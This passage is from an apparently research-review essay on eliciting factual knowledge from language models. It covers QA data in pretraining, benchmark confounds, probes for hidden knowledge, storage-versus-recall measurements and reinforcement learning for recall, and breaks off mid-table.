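In most of the experiments so far, the model learned the documents first and trained on questions afterwards. Models that train on questions first can sometimes answer questions about many more of the same facts, which suggests that QA data affects how a model stores facts as well as how it recalls them. Developers now include QA data in pretraining, so a recent base model may already have trained on millions of questions before researchers fine-tune it on sixty.

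### Questions before documents

In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2 on facts that were mostly too recent for its original training data. They took the opening sections of Wikipedia articles about 2023 and had another language model write about five questions on each. The test questions covered 256 film articles, and the models trained on these articles but never on the questions. Another 1,720 film articles and their questions were available for training.

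The table gives the share of test questions that each model answered with an exact match.

| Training | Llama-2 7B (%) | Llama-2 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 | 17.2 |
| Test articles, plus 64 QA pairs to preserve the answer format | 27.6 | 41.7 |
| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3 | 46.4 |
| All articles and practice questions mixed together | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Practice questions, then test articles | 28.6 | 49.7 |
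| Practice questions and articles mixed, then test articles | 45.4 | 62.7 |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2 | 78.2 |

The third row shows the usual order, with documents first and questions later. By the end of the document stage, the smaller model could predict the articles almost perfectly, yet it answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly. Exact matching is strict, so the highest realistic score is closer to the 72.2% in the last row than to 100%. Even so, the model failed to recall most of the facts in the articles when questioned.

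Training on practice questions before the test articles raised the score to 45.4%. It rose to 48.1% when the smaller model first trained on the practice questions alone, then on those questions with their articles, and finally on the test articles. The method in the fourth row resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's mixed training on biographies, and it also scored higher than the usual order.

### Learning the format or learning to store facts

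If the practice questions only taught Llama-2 how to answer, their place in the training order shouldn't matter much. Jiang and colleagues tested this with variations on the 7-billion-parameter model.

The model seems to need very little training to learn the question-and-answer format. When it trained on the test articles and then on all of the roughly 8,500 practice questions, it scored 27.1%, no better than the 27.6% it reached with 64 QA pairs. Repeating the test articles during the question stage left the score at 30.2%, so forgetting doesn't explain the poor result of the usual order.

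Practice with articles alone didn't help. A model that trained on the practice articles and then on the test articles scored 26.9%, so the benefit depended on the questions.

The most direct evidence comes from changing the order of questions and articles within the practice stage. Each question and each article appeared three times, and the test articles always came last. The model answered 38.2% of the test questions correctly when a film's practice questions came before its article, and 27.2% when they came after. Both models had the same practice in answering, so the 11-point difference must come from something else, most likely how they learned to store facts from an article.

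One of the film articles contains the sentence "Editing was handled by Jennifer Lame", which doesn't name the film. A model can predict her name from the surrounding text without linking it to *Oppenheimer*. If it has already learned to answer "Who handled the editing of Oppenheimer?", it may form that link when it trains on the article, and then make similar links when it trains on articles about other films. This would fit Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that extraction depends on linking a fact to a name, but Jiang and colleagues' scores don't show directly which links the model formed.

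The effect extends beyond films. Practice on other topics raised the smaller model's accuracy on the film questions to 36.9%, compared with 23.6% for the usual order. It also helped with Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, where accuracy rose from 29.6% to 58.1%. But the effect takes repetition. After one pass through the practice material instead of three, the model scored 33.3% on the film test, three points above the usual order.

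### Study material written by a model

Rewriting a document is another way to change how a model stores it. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) had a model suggest ways to study each document, such as drawing analogies or linking a fact to related ones. The model then applied each suggestion to produce new training text.

They compared this with simpler methods, using Llama 3.1 8B and about 4 billion words of generated text per method. One test used 3,449 questions about obscure Wikipedia facts from the SimpleQA benchmark, and the other used the FinanceBench questions that ask for information from company filings.

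| Training text | SimpleQA subset (%) | FinanceBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 18.4 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9 | 44.2 |
| Active reading, no test in mind | 63.3 | 66.2 |
| Active reading, aimed at the type of test | 66.3 | 61.5 |
| None, but with the document in the prompt | 65.9 | 84.7 |

On the SimpleQA subset, the model trained with active reading did about as well from memory as the model without this training did when given the document. Active reading also worked better than training on generated questions, even though the generated QA data covered the most answers when Lin and colleagues checked 100 test questions. They think active reading worked better because its text was more varied.

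This is mainly teaching, because the generated text contained the facts in the test. But Llama's pretraining almost certainly included the Wikipedia articles too, so some of the gain may come from making weakly stored facts easier to recall, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

The method also helped at a much larger scale. Lin and colleagues generated a trillion tokens from six million Wikipedia articles and mixed them with ordinary pretraining data. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.5% on the full SimpleQA, up from 7.3%, while the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 17.1%. On Natural Questions, which covers better-known facts, the model's score rose only from 29.0% to 31.2%.

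In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) converted web pages into instructions and answers, copying at least 80% of each answer from the page, and pretrained a 1.8-billion-parameter model only on this data. The model scored 33.0% on MixEval, which combines questions from TriviaQA, MMLU and other benchmarks. A model trained on the same number of tokens from the original pages scored 24.0%.

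Better storage may not explain the whole nine-point gap. The second model had little practice in answering questions, and Patel and colleagues tested it without fine-tuning. They found that it could respond in a usable format, but a short round of QA training might still have closed part of the gap.

### What current base models have trained on

Developers of open models now often add QA data in midtraining, a late and fairly short stage of pretraining on carefully chosen text. Midtraining comes before post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant.

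Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens, of which 13.9% were generated QA data and 6.1% were instructions with responses (*Olmo 3*, 2025). Together these came to about 144 million documents. One of the stated aims was "better knowledge elicitation through QA", so the developers were trying to elicit knowledge during pretraining, whereas the sixty examples are supposed to do so afterwards.

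Question-like text can also enter pretraining earlier. Hugging Face trained *SmolLM3* (2025) on 11 trillion tokens, including Stack Exchange from the start, mathematical questions and answers after 8 trillion tokens, and instruction data after 10 trillion. Olmo 3's developers scored web pages for the main stage with a filter trained to favour text resembling instruction and chat data, then repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times.

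More recent models follow similar recipes. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists examples in the style of fine-tuning data in NVIDIA's pretraining mixture. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes a public NVIDIA dataset of this kind that includes MMLU-style general-knowledge questions. *IQuest-Q1* (October 2026) reports QA pairs in midtraining.

Even when an experiment keeps the test facts out of its sixty training examples, the base model may have learned to answer questions in pretraining, and may even have trained on a question about the same fact. Olmo 3's midtraining data, for instance, includes 16 million documents of questions written from Wikipedia passages. A gain from sixty examples is therefore no longer evidence that plain text alone made the facts extractable.

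The problem may already affect Llama-2. Jiang and colleagues suggest that QA data in its pretraining text taught the model to extract facts, which would explain why training on questions after documents helped Llama-2 more than it helped Allen-Zhu and Li's models.

### Training on the test task

Practice with a type of question can also make one base model look more knowledgeable than another. In a small trial for *Olmo 3*, adding multiple-choice questions written from Reddit posts raised the score on MMLU from 55.6% to 58.8%, but the score on questions that require a written answer fell from 53.4% to 52.5%. If the Reddit questions had mainly added knowledge, both scores should have risen.

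Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured this effect across 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Training on the test task means using knowledge of a benchmark's type of question during training, without necessarily using the benchmark's own questions. They compared models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices, and fitted this equation:

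accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, C is the computation used in pretraining, and c is the point at which models start to do better than chance. The slope α measures the benefit of more computation. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation.

That advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the remaining difference was small and not statistically significant.

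They also deliberately gave some of the older models a similar advantage by fine-tuning only those models. The advantage disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole group further.

For factual knowledge, the most useful result came from changing the format of MMLU. Instead of listing four options and asking for a letter, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to the text of each answer. The newer models' advantage disappeared without any fine-tuning. On two other benchmarks, the reverse change created an advantage that hadn't been there before. Newer models seem to have been better at multiple-choice questions, not to have stored more facts for the same amount of computation. (They may still know more in total if they had more computation.)

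Equal practice also changed how model families compared. Pythia, an older family whose pretraining data probably contained few such questions, scored no better than chance on MMLU. Qwen 1.5, whose developers had deliberately put instruction data into pretraining, scored far higher. After the same fine-tuning on 100,000 questions, both families followed nearly the same trend. This is fairly good evidence that Pythia had gained knowledge in pretraining that it couldn't yet use on the test, although the fine-tuning could also have taught it some of the answers.

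The gain from QA training is therefore a poor measure of how much knowledge a model has stored. It may be large only because pretraining included little question-and-answer data, or small because pretraining included a lot.

Fine-tuning on so many examples takes a lot of resources, and suitable data doesn't exist for every task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a method that needs fewer resources, using one training example followed by reinforcement learning on the benchmark's questions. The method made model rankings on two mathematics benchmarks more consistent with each other, much as ordinary fine-tuning does.

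Equal practice can't correct for answers a model has memorised from the benchmark. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested for this on 20 benchmarks and found that some base models could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that weren't in the prompt. When they gave no credit for those questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the rankings changed.

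### What a clean test would need

To find out what knowledge can be extracted from a model trained only on plain text, researchers need a model that hasn't yet trained on QA data. The easiest source is a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through pretraining. A SmolLM3 checkpoint from before 8 trillion tokens would predate the added mathematical questions and the instruction data, but it would already have trained on Stack Exchange.

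*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) used checkpoints to find when facts became available in different formats. Sentence completion emerged at 70,000 training steps, open questions at 85,000, ordinary multiple choice at 99,000, and a harder form of multiple choice only at 868,000. Because open questions emerged so early, QA data added near the end of pretraining can't have been necessary for them in that model, though the early web text may have contained questions.

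Developers lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each weight change, towards the end of training. This affects scores, so comparing an early checkpoint with the finished model isn't quite fair. A better comparison, suggested by the short trials in *Olmo 3*, would be to finish training two copies of one checkpoint, one on web text alone and the other on half web text and half QA data. Researchers could test both on the same held-out facts, first with few-shot prompts and again after fine-tuning on the same sixty examples. If the web-only copy scored lower at first but matched the other after fine-tuning, the QA data would have been unnecessary for extracting those facts.

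The strongest test would remove QA data from all pretraining data. Filters miss some of it, so researchers could also insert invented facts into ordinary documents, as Wei and colleagues did with biographies in *Hubble*. No web page could then contain a question about those facts, but the model might still have learned to answer questions about people from questions on other pages. Fully generated text like Allen-Zhu and Li's rules out both kinds of question, but it is much simpler than web text.

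## Facts that are stored but not given as answers

Assistants such as GPT-5 have been trained on far more than sixty question-and-answer examples, yet they still fail to answer some questions about facts they seem to store. Researchers have looked for these facts by reading a model's activations and by giving it the text that usually comes before the fact. They found a gap between storage and recall with both methods, but its size depends heavily on what counts as stored.

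### Scoring answers from inside the model

In *Inside-Out*, researchers collected many candidate answers to each question and tested whether a model's correct answers could be told apart from its incorrect ones. They gave each candidate a score and counted how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one:

K = correct–incorrect pairs ranked in the right order / all correct–incorrect pairs

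K is 1 if every correct answer scores above every incorrect one. Random scores would give about 0.5.

Some scores use only the model's output, such as the probability that it generates an answer or judges it correct when asked. The internal score comes from a probe, the kind of classifier that Allen-Zhu and Li used on their invented biographies. The probe uses the model's activations for a question and a candidate answer to estimate whether the answer is correct.

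One question for Gemma 2 9B was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Two candidate answers were correct and four were incorrect, which makes eight pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
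| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above three of the incorrect answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it scores every candidate below 0.5, so it would classify both correct answers as wrong. K depends only on the order of the scores, so a gap as small as 0.080 to 0.065 counts as much as a larger one.

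The researchers say that a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the average K is significantly higher with an internal score than with any score based on its output. They tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and 1,000 random samples. They also added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the model hadn't produced it.

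The probe had the highest K for every model and topic. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output score. The difference was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These percentages are relative, so a K of 0.70, for example, is 40% higher than a K of 0.50.

Generation probability is at a disadvantage in this test because the incorrect candidates are answers the model generated, while many of the correct ones are there only because the researchers added them. The probability of judging an answer correct doesn't have this disadvantage. It was always the best output score, and the probe still did better. Llama's gap was small because it was fairly good at judging answers it was unlikely to generate.

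### Correct answers that never come up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. The model still seemed to store some of the correct answers that it failed to give. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every incorrect candidate even though the model had never generated it. The share was 7.2% when the researchers counted only questions where the model's probability of generating that answer was also below 1%.

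Chance is unlikely to explain many of these cases. The spouse questions averaged more than 200 different candidate answers each, so a random ranking would rarely put the correct one first.

This knowledge is hard to use. The models answered 21.2% of the questions correctly with greedy decoding and 23.7% when the researchers picked the sample with the highest probe score. If the reference answer had always been among the candidates, the same method would have reached 32.0%. Closing that gap by sampling more answers would take a lot of compute, since 1,000 samples weren't enough.

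At least one sample was correct for 44.3% of the questions, so for about a fifth of all questions the samples included the right answer but the probe ranked another answer higher. The model may have produced many of those correct answers by chance.

### What else the probe could have learned

A probe is itself trained on questions and answers, so it might learn the task instead of reading what the model has stored. The *Inside-Out* researchers took several precautions:

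- They trained the probe on 2,000 questions and removed any that were also in the test. For spouses, they also made sure that a person named in a training question wasn't an answer in the test, or the reverse.
- They used a linear classifier, which can only add up the activations with different weights. Training it on half as many questions gave nearly the same performance.
- They trained it on a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question, both generated by the model. With invented wrong answers, the probe could have learned to detect what the model finds improbable.
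- They used only training questions that the model had answered correctly, so that the probe would learn to compare answers and not to recognise familiar questions.

The first precaution makes it very unlikely that the probe learned the test facts from its own training. The probe could still have learned to favor answers the model gives high probability, because its correct training answers came from greedy decoding and its incorrect ones from random sampling. But a probe that relied on probability would give a very low rank to an answer the model never generated, so this can't explain the 9%.

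Clues in the answers themselves are harder to rule out. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had models write logical conclusions and tried to predict which were correct. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, worked at least as well as probes. Those models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot, whereas the wrong husband's name looks much like the right one. However, the reference answers in *Inside-Out* came from a database, and most of the answers they were compared with came from random sampling, so the probe may have favoured names that looked complete and properly written.

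A probe trained on the text alone would help to test this. Another control is to use a different model's activations, as *Masked by Consensus* (2026) does for predicting whether a model's answers are correct. If the second model's activations worked just as well, the signal might be general plausibility, although both models could have stored the same facts.

Villuri and colleagues also argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already visible in a model's output probabilities. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. It answered "yes" every time, though only half of the conclusions followed. But its probability of "yes" relative to "no" was higher for a valid conclusion than for an invalid one 89% of the time, compared with 96% for a probe's score. Requiring a higher relative probability before counting an answer as "yes" raised accuracy from 50%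 to 81%. With Qwen3-8B, the probe's advantage almost disappeared.

This explanation doesn't account for the gap in *Inside-Out*. A model that is biased toward judging answers correct will give them all high scores, but K depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Villuri and colleagues studied logic and maze problems, which require a model to work out an answer, so probes may add more when the answer is a stored fact.

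### What commercial models store and recall

Calderon and colleagues used only prompts to test whether models store and recall facts from Wikipedia, because companies rarely give outsiders access to the activations of their best models. They tested 13 models with ten prompts per fact, including four multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every prompt eight times and passed a prompt if more than half of its gradable answers were correct.

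The table shows results for eight of the models. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Model | Stored facts (%) | Stored but not recalled without thinking (%) | Stored but not recalled even with thinking (%) | Share of stored facts recalled without thinking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 25.8 | 10.9 | 74 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2 | 24.0 | 11.4 | 75 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 33.7 | 12.2 | 65 |
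| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 35.5 | 17.6 | 61 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6 | 29.9 | 19.6 | 69 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4 | 40.2 | 31.6 | 47 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.9 | 32.5 | 28.9 | 24 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3 | 13.5 | 13.0 | 6 |

Gemini 3 and GPT-5 stored nearly all the facts, so most of their errors were failures of recall. Even with thinking, they missed 11–12% of all the facts despite having stored them.

Gemma 3 1B could recall only 6% of its stored facts without thinking, while the 27-billion-parameter version could recall 47% (last column). This is evidence against Calderon and colleagues' conclusion from the Gemma models that a larger model stores more but doesn't necessarily recall better. Recall failures make up a larger share of all facts in the bigger model because the smaller one stores so few facts.

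OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, so these figures describe an earlier generation. A newer version isn't always better, since GPT-5.2 stored fewer facts than GPT-5 and more often failed to recall the ones it did store.

The storage test also has no baseline for guessing. *LUMOS* (2026) criticises research on model knowledge for rarely checking what was in the training data. Calderon and colleagues chose Wikipedia because developers almost certainly train on it. They tried to exclude details that the preceding text would give away, but a hundred words about a band still narrow down who its bassist could be. Running the same test on facts from after a model's training would show how often the model can guess from the article alone.

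### How the scoring widens the gap

Part of this gap comes from the scoring rules, which require a model to pass only one of the two prompts that include the article's opening but all four questions that omit it.

One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. Suppose a model gets these results, which are invented:

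| Prompt | Correct answers out of 8 | Passed? |
|---|---|---|
| Article opening, ending at "along with bassist" | 3 | No |
| Article opening, followed by a question about the bassist | 5 | Yes |
| Question about the bassist, in the article's wording | 7 | Yes |
| Question about the bassist, in everyday wording | 6 | Yes |
| Question about the band, in the article's wording | 5 | Yes |
| Question about the band, in everyday wording | 4 | No |

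The fact counts as stored because the model passed one of the first two prompts, but as not known because the model answered the last question correctly only half the time. The model was right in 22 of 32 attempts without the article and in 8 of 16 with it. The benchmark would therefore record a failure to recall a fact that the model produced more reliably without the article.

The effect can be large. If a model had an independent 80% chance of passing each prompt, it would be counted as storing 96% of facts but knowing only 41%. In practice, results on different prompts about the same fact tend to be correlated, which makes the effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

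Calderon and colleagues tried pass marks other than one half, and their main conclusions held, but they kept the either-or-all rule. That rule matters most for the reverse questions, such as those about the band. In the larger models, 40–50% of the facts that were not known without thinking failed only on reverse questions. In those cases, someone who asked who played bass in Love and Money would get the right answer.

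The benchmark already has the prompts for a fairer comparison. One of the storage prompts is essentially the article's opening followed by the direct question. Comparing its score with the score for the direct question alone would show how much the opening helps, with each score coming from a single prompt.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

Calderon and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to separate popular facts from rare ones. Gemini 3 Pro stored 99.5% of the facts in the most popular fifth and 94.5% of those in the least popular fifth. When it answered without thinking first, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but 63.3% of the stored rare ones. They conclude that large models store most rare facts and mainly have trouble recalling them.

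The scoring could produce much of this pattern too. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of passing each prompt about a popular fact and an 80% chance for a rare one. It would be scored as storing 99% of the popular facts and 96% of the rare ones, but as knowing only 66% and 41%. The same 10-point difference on each prompt would appear as a 3-point gap in storage and a 25-point gap in recall.

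The comparison between direct and reverse questions is fairer, because a model has to answer two questions correctly in each direction. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts on direct questions and 74% on reverse ones, and 12 of the 13 models did better on direct questions. Berglund and colleagues had earlier called this the reversal curse. A model trained on "A is B" often can't answer the question "What is B?"

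The gap between direct and reverse questions disappeared when the models could choose from four answers. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have stored the link in both directions but fail to recall it in reverse.

Alternatively, a model that sees "Love and Money" among the options can recall that the band's bassist is Bobby Paterson and choose that option, even if it can't recall the band from his name. The multiple-choice results show that the model has stored the fact, but not that it can recall each name from the other. This would fit Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model may link a fact to only some of the words around it.

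Across 104 comparisons, Calderon and colleagues found no significant difference in overall success rates between questions in the article's wording and questions in everyday language. Because these tests compared only overall rates, a model may still fail on one wording of a particular fact.

### Why thinking helps with simple facts

Thinking helped the models trained to do it, even on questions with no steps to work through, such as where Oasis played their first show. By thinking, these models recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall without it, and at most 20% of the facts that they hadn't stored.

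Thinking helped most where recall had been weakest. It raised GPT-5's recall by 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones, which cut the gap between them from 9 points to 2. It also helped Gemini 3 Pro more with rare facts than with popular ones.

In models trained to think, thinking also made the correct answers more consistent, which suggests that it does more than raise the chance of a right answer by making the answers more varied. Gemma 3, by contrast, thinks only when a prompt tells it to work step by step. That prompt made the larger Gemma models more likely to get at least one of eight answers right, but less likely to get most of them right.

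*Thinking to Recall* tests the causes more directly, using models that can answer with thinking switched on or off. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original text. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions.

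The model seems to use the extra tokens for computation before it answers. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the gain doesn't come just from switching on the thinking mode. On SimpleQA Verified, performance improved as the filler grew to about 2,000 tokens, then declined.

The content of the thinking also matters. The researchers extracted the facts the model had recalled while thinking, removed statements that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with thinking switched off. The model did better with these facts than with filler of the same length. For instance, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off, it gave a wrong name. It named the seventh king when given filler, but correctly named Birendra when given the list of earlier kings it had recalled.

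In another of the paper's comparisons, the model scored 27.9% on SimpleQA Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions with real thinking. If those scores are comparable with the filler results, extra computation accounts for most of the gain when the model answers only once. The recalled facts seem to matter more over many attempts, since filler never matched real thinking on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct.

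Recalling related facts can also lead a model to a wrong answer if some of those facts are false. When all the facts in its thinking were correct, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 41.4% of the SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but some of it remained in comparisons of different attempts at the same question.

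Keeping only the attempts whose recalled facts were all correct would raise accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%. But the researchers checked the facts with web search, so this isn't a way to improve closed-book answers.

### Training models to recall with rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model generates several answers to a question, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used this in *Beyond Reasoning* to improve a model's recall when it answers without thinking first. They rewarded only correct answers and removed test questions about facts in the training set. The table shows the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on held-out facts.

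| Training | TriviaQA (%) | Natural Questions (%) | PopQA (%) | SimpleQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond Meta's own | 63.5 | 30.2 | 23.5 | 5.4 |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 62.4 | 29.5 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 46.4 | 31.4 | 4.7 |

Ordinary fine-tuning on QA data did not improve accuracy on TriviaQA or Natural Questions, perhaps because Meta had already trained this model to answer questions. On PopQA, its gain was about three quarters as large as the gain from reinforcement learning. Across three models and the three easier benchmarks, reinforcement learning improved accuracy by about 10 points on average.

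Some of that gain may come from the grading. Another language model graded the answers, both for the rewards and for the test. Yang and colleagues compared its grades with human grades on 200 answers, and every disagreement was a correct answer that the grading model had marked wrong. This happened with 11% of the answers given before training and 5% of those given after. If the sample is representative, about six points of the measured improvement came from correct answers becoming easier for the grading model to recognise.

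Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, report an even clearer effect of answer format. They used reinforcement learning to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to think before answering TriviaQA questions. Its score rose by 27.1 points when answers had to match the reference exactly, but by only 9.9 points, from 60.1% to 70.0%, when the scoring allowed extra words.

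The gain on the looser score is better evidence of improved recall, though the model's thinking didn't look much deeper. In many of the cases where only the trained model was right, it simply reached the correct answer sooner. The model also improved from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, which it hadn't trained on.

Models don't always use their reasoning well to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt found that adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt, with no extra training, raised GPT-5.2's score on Natural Questions from 57.0% to 58.1%, although the model already reasoned before answering.

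Yang and colleagues' sampling results suggest that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to give answers it could already produce. They sampled 128 answers to each test question before training. Of the questions in the Natural Questions dataset that the model first got wrong, training corrected about 52% of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, but only 6–13% of those with none. After training, one or two attempts were often as successful as 16 to 32 had been before. With 256 attempts, the model did almost as well before training as after.

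Thinking had a different effect in *Thinking to Recall*, where its advantage often grew with the number of attempts. Thinking may therefore help a model find answers that it rarely finds by sampling alone, whereas rewards make the answers it can already find come first. The two studies used different models and questions, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The most useful training questions were those the model seemed least able to answer. Questions the model never answered correctly in 128 samples made up about 18% of the training data, yet training on them alone produced 83% of the improvement from training on all the data. Gekhman and colleagues found nearly the opposite for fine-tuning on QA data, where unknown facts did the most harm. The results probably differ because QA data supplies an answer that the model may have no basis for, while reinforcement learning can only reward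 an answer that the model has generated.

Some of those rare successes are probably lucky guesses, and rewarding them would teach the model new facts about the training questions. But this can't directly explain gains on held-out facts. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) further separates teaching new facts from extracting stored ones by training on rare facts and testing on other kinds of relation. After the training, the model gave common facts that the researchers couldn't extract before.

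Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve SimpleQA scores in Yang and colleagues' experiment or in Ma and Hewitt's. In Ma and Hewitt's, the score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%. Yang and colleagues' models so rarely produced a correct answer to these questions that training had almost no correct answers to reward.

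## Telling elicitation from teaching

When a model correctly answers a question about a held-out fact, it can't have learned the fact during fine-tuning. Skills such as mathematics have no equivalent test. A model fine-tuned on a thousand word problems may learn a method that also solves new ones, or it may already have had the method and only learned to use it when asked. The test score rises in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model had the method before fine-tuning.

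The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's capabilities, so it covers skills as well as facts. Its critics and defenders mostly agree that more training data improves scores on mathematics and that shallow changes to a model produce only part of the improvement. They disagree about whether this counts against the hypothesis, because its original wording doesn't define "capabilities".

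### More examples keep helping

If fine-tuning only teaches a format, scores should stop rising after a few examples. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that they keep rising. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-hop questions, which require a model to combine two facts. Accuracy followed a power law:

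P = a × D^(1/b)

Here P is the accuracy in per cent, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. For Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, a is 19.47 and b is 7.66. The fitted curve gives 35.5% with 100 examples, 48.0% with 1,000 and 62.4% with the full 7,500. It fitted the scores well over the range tested, but it can't hold indefinitely because it would pass 100% at about 280,000 examples.

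A defender of the hypothesis can argue from the same curve that most of the gain comes at the start. The model reaches more than half of its final accuracy with 100 examples, and beyond 1,000, each further percentage point takes about 450 more examples. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* makes this argument about large instruction datasets. Scores improved with up to 14.3 million examples in one mathematics dataset, but on the elicitation view the early examples still account for most of the improvement.

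Raghavendra and colleagues also compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on the 1,000 LIMA examples and the other on 1,000 GSM8K examples. The LIMA version scored 14.7% on GSM8K, and the GSM8K version scored 46.5%. When GPT-4o judged the same responses, it preferred the LIMA version's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K version's 0.24% of the time. This adds to the doubts about LIMA's evidence, which came from preference ratings.

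The 32-point difference in accuracy could still come from format. The GSM8K examples break each problem into smaller questions and answer them in turn, and a base model that copies this approach may solve more problems without any new skill. To check, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes of Llama-3 models trained on 0, 100, 1,000 and all the examples. Format errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while errors in reasoning and arithmetic continued to fall.

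So the later gains aren't due to layout. But Raghavendra and colleagues say the models may have either improved their reasoning or learned to apply it effectively. The second explanation is elicitation, and counting errors can't rule it out.

Their experiment with new facts leaves a similar doubt. They wrote questions about 100 news events that happened after Llama-3-8B's training data ended. They then took the base model and a version already trained on older multi-hop questions, and fine-tuned both on the direct questions about the events. The table gives each model's accuracy on multi-hop questions about the same events.

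| Access to the news events | Base model (%) | Model trained on multi-hop questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning on the events | 37 | 55 |
| The event in the prompt | 34 | 71 |

Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model learn new facts and use them. The second row only weakly supports the claim about learning, because fine-tuning on the events added 25 points to one model's score and 28 to the other's. The difference is larger in the third row, where putting the event in the prompt added 22 points for the base model and 44 for the model with multi-hop training. Multi-hop training seems to have helped the model use a fact in its prompt much more than it helped the model store one.

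### Changing only the output layer

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) distinguished superficial from deep changes by where they occur in the network. In its last step, a language model multiplies its internal representation of the text by a matrix to produce a score for every possible next token. Changing only this matrix can change which tokens score highest, but it can't change how the earlier layers relate one part of the text to another.

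Chen and colleagues froze the rest of the LLaMA-2 base models and trained this output layer to match the next-token probabilities of Meta's chat versions. They used no outside answers, so that the base models wouldn't pick up knowledge that the chat models lacked. The table compares the results with those from the URIAL prompt and from fine-tuning on LIMA. The TruthfulQA score is the share of responses that are both true and informative.

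| Model | GSM8K, 7B (%) | GSM8K, 13B (%) | TruthfulQA, 7B (%) | TruthfulQA, 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 |
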